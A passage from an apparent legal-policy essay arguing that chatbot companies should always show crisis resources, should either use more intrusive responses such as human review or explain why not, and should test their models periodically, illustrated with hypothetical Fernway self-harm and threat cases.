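Because the first condition includes a date, claimants cannot rely on a later model or on a prompt an expert wrote with hindsight. They could prove this condition and the detector's accuracy with logs or the evaluator's tests described earlier. Under the second and fourth conditions, a weak detector could justify a helpline message but not a call to the police.

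Companies know more about their own costs, so they should have to prove that a response was too burdensome. They should also have to produce the record of their reasons. If a company kept no record or refused to disclose one, the court could presume that the company had no good reason, much as the EU directive presumes a defect when a manufacturer withholds evidence.

A useful record would be short but specific. Fernway might write that it tested the shelved tool on 20,000 old conversations in March, that one flag in eight was correct, and that it could not hire enough reviewers to check every flag. It might then write that it would turn on the automatic helpline message, limit human review to the highest-scoring conversations, and reconsider in September. A statement that the tool was "not aligned with product priorities" would be too vague to qualify. The record should also name whoever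 made the decision.

### Use it, explain or neither

This rule is a form of "use it or explain," an approach British company law has applied to corporate governance since the 1990s. Listed companies must follow a code of good practice or explain why they have not. Companies can depart from rules that don't suit them, but they can also abuse that freedom. Sridhar Arcot, Valentina Bruno and Antoine Faure-Grimaud found in a 2010 study that British companies often gave standard, uninformative explanations.

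For this reason a court or regulator must be able to reject a bad explanation, and a company should not gain immunity just by writing an explanation. Companies may still write cautiously, because an honest estimate of the deaths a tool could prevent would be strong evidence against them at trial. The presumption against missing or vague records gives them a reason to be specific, but it won't entirely remove the temptation to hold back.

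A duty to use every sufficiently accurate capability, with no excuses allowed, would avoid disputes over whether a company had a good reason for not using one. Such a duty works best when the danger is easy to identify and the response is mild, as with showing a helpline number to someone who writes that he plans to kill himself. New York and California were therefore right to allow no excuses for failing to do this. An equally strict duty to have people read every flag, or to report every threat, would do much more harm when the software was wrong and would give companies a stronger reason not to build detectors.

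If the law imposed no duty, users would be protected from new surveillance and companies would be free to experiment. Companies would still have commercial reasons to prevent some harm, and ordinary negligence law would still apply when a chatbot made a suicide or an attack more likely. But a company could leave a cheap, accurate safety tool switched off indefinitely without telling anyone why, and the people best placed to object would not know the tool existed.

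So the law should probably require developers to always offer crisis resources, and to either use more intrusive responses, such as human review, or explain why they don't. It should require trained staff to decide promptly whether to report a threat to the police and to record that decision, but not to report every threat.

### Three tests of the rule

Fernway and its users provide a test of how this combination would work. The table shows what would follow from the two simpler approaches.

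| Case | Flat duty to use every accurate capability | No special duty |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored self-harm flag | Fernway must act on every flag | The family must establish an ordinary duty of care |
| Unreported threat | Fernway must report it, even if reviewers have doubts | The victim must establish a special relationship or another source of duty |
| Unasked general model | Fernway must look for abilities with no clear limit | Fernway can remain ignorant unless negligence law gives it a reason to test |

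In the ignored-flag case, Fernway's logs prove that it had the capability before the man died. If its classifier is as good as the suicide classifier described earlier, a flag would justify a helpline message and human review but not a call to the police.

With three million users, the classifier would produce about 34,000 flags a week. At five minutes each, reading them all would take about 70 full-time reviewers. Fernway might reasonably decide to read only the highest scores, but it would have to record that decision. It recorded no such decision and stopped reading the queue. It also had no good reason to withhold the automatic helpline message, so it broke both parts of the rule. A regulator could fine it, but his family would still have to prove that a message or a reviewer would probably have saved him.

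In the threat case, a user tells the chatbot that he will kill his former wife on Friday, and a trained reviewer reads the conversation. If she thinks there is an 80% chance that the threat is real, Fernway should report it, because that exceeds the three-in-four standard suggested earlier for police visits. If she puts the chance at 40%, Fernway may decide not to call the police, but it should consider a second review or closing the account. Fernway should send its crisis message in both cases.

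Human review also makes a report easier to use in an American prosecution. Police who read only the messages that a Fernway employee has already read are less likely to face the problem in *Wilson*. Human review helps less with this if the law forces the employee to read the messages, which is another reason not to require it for every flag.

In the Tumbler Ridge case, the rule would have required OpenAI to record in June 2025 what its reviewers recommended, who made the final decision and why. Much of the present dispute is about those facts. The record might also have shown whether OpenAI considered that the police could know things it did not, such as whether the shooter had access to guns. The rule would not automatically have made OpenAI liable for failing to report her.

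In the case of the unasked model, Fernway had never checked whether its general model could recognize suicidal users. A company can't explain its decision about an ability it has not discovered, so the rule needs a limited duty to test. Once a year and before each major release, Fernway would have to test how well its model recognizes each danger named in the law, using a standard set of conversations and a fixed amount of engineering time.

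If Fernway skipped the test and an expert later showed that the test would have revealed a usable detector, the company would be liable for any harm the detector would probably have prevented. If Fernway ran the test and the model did badly, the company would not be liable merely because someone found a better prompt a year later. It also would not be liable for failing to notice a gambling addiction if the law did not list gambling. A small company that builds its chatbot on another laboratory's model could rely on that laboratory's test results unless it had changed the model in ways that might affect them.
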